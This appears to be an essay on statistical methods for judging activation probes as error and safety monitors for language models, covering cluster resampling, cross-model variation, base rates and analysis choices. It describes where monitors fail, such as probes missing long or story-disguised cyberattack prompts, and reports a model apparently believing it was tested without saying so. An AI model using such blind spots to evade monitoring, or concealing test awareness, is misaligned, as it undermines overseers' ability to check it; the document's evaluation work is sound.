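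σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(Nn),

where σ_b² is the variance between volunteers and σ_w² the variance within them. A fixed-effects analysis leaves out the first term. More scans per volunteer reduce only the second term, so a claim about people in general needs more people.

### Resampling whole questions

Probing studies can overstate their sample size by counting related tokens or answers as independent. If a researcher labels every token of a wrong answer "wrong", 50 wrong answers of 200 tokens each give 10,000 examples but only 50 independent labels. Several answers to the same question are also related. Keeping them all in either the training set or the test set prevents leakage, but it doesn't correct a confidence interval that treats each answer as independent.

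Cluster resampling does correct it. An ordinary bootstrap estimates a score's uncertainty by repeatedly drawing test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score. A cluster bootstrap draws whole questions instead and keeps all the answers to each one.

Suppose a probe classifies ten answers to each of four questions. It gets all ten right on three questions and two right on the fourth, so its accuracy is 32/40, or 80%.

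- Drawing 40 individual answers gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 93%.
- Drawing four questions leaves out the hard one in (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of the draws, and accuracy is then 100%. The hard question appears once in 42% of draws (accuracy 80%), twice in 21% (60%), and three or four times in 5% (40% or 20%). The 95% interval runs from 40% to 100%.

Even the second interval is unreliable, because four questions can't show how much questions vary.

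For larger datasets, n answers, with m answers to each question, carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. With 1,000 questions, ten answers to each and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones. Collecting 100 answers to each question instead raises this only to about 1,980.

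Carmichael used a cluster bootstrap, resampling whole documents, in the study of how well probes predict a model's loss on each token. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partial correlation was 0.238, with a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.270. Whole documents are the right unit to resample, but with only 30 resamples, each end of the interval depends on the one or two most extreme draws.

### One model standing for all

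If the claim is about language models in general, each model counts as one data point. In Carmichael's results, seven probes trained from different random starting points gave similar partial correlations for each model, with a standard deviation of 0.032 or less. But across 14 models from six families, the partial correlations ranged from 0.091 to 0.313, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. A researcher who had tested only Mistral 7B, where the seven probes differed by about 0.001, would have had a very precise estimate for that model but no way to know that the signal is close to absent in Llama 3.1 8B.

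Carmichael also fitted a model with a random intercept for each language model. A separate permutation test gave weak evidence of a difference between families (p = 0.053), even though the study contains hundreds of thousands of tokens per model.

### A signal that training removed

Carmichael's most informative comparison uses Pythia, a suite of open models trained with nearly the same recipe on the same text. The models differ in size, number of layers and number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. After controlling for confidence, Carmichael found partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38 in most Pythia models. The correlation was about 0.10 in three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads, one with 410 million parameters and two with 1.4 billion. That is below 0.15, which Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. A small neural network probe did not recover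 the signal at either size.

Saved checkpoints show that both models had the signal near the start of training, with a partial correlation of 0.315 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.297 in the one with 1.4 billion. Both correlations fell below the detection limit around step 16,000 of 143,000. The smaller model recovered and finished at 0.246, while the larger one finished at 0.106. The larger model also became better at predicting text, so a developer who watched only its performance would not have noticed the loss.

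Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal disappeared. A permutation test gives p = 1/28 (0.036) because, of the 28 possible pairs among the eight sizes, the two with 24 layers and 16 heads have the lowest scores. But any two lowest scorers would give that p-value if a researcher grouped them after seeing the results. Two other Pythia models also share a shape, with 32 layers and 32 heads, so the chance that the two lowest scorers would match in shape is 2/28, or 7%. Adding the third run lowers the p-value to 0.012, but that run is a near-copy of the second, trained on a deduplicated version of the same text, so counting it as a separate case is mild pseudoreplication.

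Probe results can also differ between models with the same dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B come from different families but have the same number of layers, heads and activations per layer, yet their partial correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's design, or from an earlier checkpoint, that a probe will work, and needs to test it on each new version.

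### One in eight confident errors

Carmichael also tested whether probes trained on Wikipedia text could find errors in question answering without further training, and compared them with a monitor that flags the answers with the lowest output confidence. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, when each monitor flagged 20% of cases, the probe caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of errors that the confidence monitor missed. Carmichael summarises this as about one in eight confident errors.

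This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that flags cases at random also catches some errors that another monitor misses. Carmichael calculated this baseline for text prediction with GPT-2, counting a token as an "error" if its loss was above the median. Beyond the errors the confidence monitor caught, random flagging caught another 13.0% of all errors, and the probe caught another 14.9%. Random flagging catches a fifth of any set of errors, so the confidence monitor must have missed about 65% of them. The probe caught about 23% of those missed errors, compared with 20% for random flagging.

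There is no such baseline for question answering. But on the text-prediction task, two Llama models with almost no signal also caught 11.6% and 12.0%, so a catch rate of one in eight is possible with little signal. A fairer test would give the confidence monitor as many flags as the two monitors combined. On fluent false answers, which are the most important for a monitor to catch, the probes' AUROCs were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556.

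### Words, formats and very long prompts

A probe can fail in a new setting because the cue it learned is missing there. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the experimenters removed the words that best predicted the label. This drop is strong evidence that the probes relied on vocabulary, but it isn't evidence that the activations contain nothing else. A score so far below 0.5 means that the edited prompts still differed in a way the probes could detect, but the probes ranked them in reverse.

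*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that seem to detect whether a model recognises a test. When the experimenters varied the format and purpose of the prompts separately, the probes responded mainly to the structured layout of benchmark questions and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

Other probes do transfer. In *I've Decided to Leak*, linear probes predicted with AUROCs above 0.90 whether a model would reveal its confidential instructions, even for new instructions and new attacks. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that a probe for sabotage by AI agents outperformed every text-reading monitor in the comparison, including at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Distribution shift, meaning a difference between training data and later data, therefore doesn't rule out probes in general, but its effect should be measured for each probe.

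The most detailed measurements come from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts, and then tested them on several other kinds of prompts, including some of up to about a million tokens with the request hidden inside. Error monitors will face the same shifts, although these probes detect harmful requests rather than wrong answers.

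| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| The same, using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe over windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
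| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because an attack that takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.1% of the average. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is to contain a token that scores highly by chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within short windows and then takes the highest average. It handles long prompts well but still misses two fifths of the attacks that another model disguised as stories.

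A test on data from the same source as the training data might have favoured the wrong design. In such tests on a set of other classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary attention probe had the highest typical AUROC, at 0.983. With Gemini, the same general design missed most long attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but was 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues also compared probe designs by resampling 100 training runs of each. The selected probe beat the averaging probe in every resample. The resampling accounts for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of test prompts, and the error bars for the overall comparison with language-model classifiers are wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, which shows that a developer can find such probes useful despite known gaps.

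### Most flags can be false alarms

A developer also has to choose a threshold, and the usefulness of the resulting flags depends on how common errors are. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then flags 400 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones, so about 17% of the flagged answers are wrong.

- It flags 400 of the 500 wrong answers.
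- It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 right answers.
- Of the 2,300 flags, 400 are real errors, or about 17%.

The share of a probe's flags that are correct is rπ/(rπ + f(1 − π)), where π is the share of answers that are wrong, r is the share of wrong answers the probe flags, and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags. If r is 80%, f is 20% and 1% of answers are wrong, only about 4% of flags are correct. If 5% of answers are wrong and r stays at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4% for half the flags to be correct.

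This problem doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers has an AUROC of 0.88. That is higher than the 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues reported for Mistral on trivia. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flags 1% of right answers, the same probe would catch only about 26% of errors, though 58% of its flags would be correct.

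Whether 17% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It is too low for a system that blocks answers automatically, which would withhold nearly five good answers for every bad one. It could still help a reviewer, who would find 400 errors by checking the 2,300 flagged answers but only about 115 by checking 2,300 answers at random. Kramár and colleagues considered both uses. When they chose thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. They also tested a system in which the probe passes only uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, this system made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was again large.

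Rare failures are also hard to test for. If a monitor catches all 30 known examples of a serious failure, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% (the 95% confidence limit). This assumes the 30 examples are independent, and if they come from three incidents, the test provides much weaker evidence.

### One dataset, seventy analyses

Even with a good test set, the result may depend on who analyses it. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team tested the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps, and their conclusions varied considerably. Conclusions varied even among teams whose brain maps were highly correlated at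 an intermediate stage, so some of the disagreement arose late in the analysis. Pooling the maps from all the teams still produced significant agreement about which regions were active. The variation is therefore a reason to distrust a single analysis, even when the data contain an answer.

Probing gives researchers similar freedom. They choose the layer, the token, the type of probe, the rule for labelling answers and the way to split the data. *Excess Separability* shows how much one such choice can matter when probing for whether a model saw a benchmark in training. In simulations with no real effect, one way of reporting the result gave false positives 3% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the comparison set.

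Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results, so they can't choose the analysis that gives the best score. In a registered replication, several teams may also follow one plan. *How strong is the rhythm of perception?* describes such a replication of a hearing experiment, in which the teams with the strongest and weakest effects might have reached opposite conclusions if each had worked alone. (Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the difference, as its authors acknowledge.)

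Neuroscientists have also begun to share complete sets of results. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides the output of 24 typical fMRI pipelines for 1,080 people, so that others can study how pipeline choice changes a finding. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues, 2022) contains all of one laboratory's recordings of a brain response to symmetry. The average response was −1.138 microvolts in published experiments and −0.801 in unpublished ones. Makin and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to differences between the experiments, but someone who read only the published work would still have expected a larger effect than the full set shows.

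Interpretability researchers have adopted these practices unevenly. Carmichael released code and result files and recorded the exact version of each model. The comparison of token-averaging rules for deception probes used an analysis fixed in advance, but *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* did not. Saying how common each practice is would require a count like Lazic's.

Preregistration also offers less protection in probing than in brain imaging, unless the plan specifies new data. A researcher can run a probe on a public model and dataset in minutes, find a good result and then register the plan. Registering a test on a model or dataset that nobody has probed removes most of this problem. Researchers can also run every reasonable combination of choices and report the whole range of scores, which would be harder in fMRI. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging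 multiverse analyzes* points out that such an analysis assumes every pipeline is correct. Researchers should therefore exclude invalid choices first, such as splits that leak, instead of averaging over them.

### How developers describe their monitors

Developers have become more interested in reading activations because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The interpretability team has therefore moved towards safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations.

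Some of these tools translate activations into text instead of producing a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks are important because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

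According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Both statements fit the evidence better than the claim that a model knows when it is wrong and a probe can read this. They are consistent with a monitor adding some protection, but they don't imply that it will catch most failures.

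### What a safety claim should specify

Cluster resampling works as well for language models as for brain scans, and researchers have little excuse for omitting it from probing studies. It needs no new data and takes seconds once the probe has scored the test answers, provided the researcher knows which answers belong to the same cluster.

Random-effects analysis is harder to apply across models because published models are not a random sample. Many share training text and design, and the next generation may differ from all of them. Researchers who make claims about language models in general should still test many families and treat each model as one case. A developer who monitors a single model can treat it as a fixed effect, provided that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask and the developer repeats the test after every update.

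Statistical methods cannot replace tests in new settings. Resampling short prompts, however many times, would not have revealed that an averaging probe misses 99% of long attacks. I would give more weight to a modest score on several deliberately different test sets than to a very high score on one.

A defensible claim about an error monitor includes the model version, the kinds of question, the threshold, the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate, with confidence intervals computed by resampling whole questions. It also includes the share of flags expected to be correct at a realistic error rate. Few error-probing studies report all of this, and an AUROC alone doesn't support a claim that a monitor will make a model safe to rely on.
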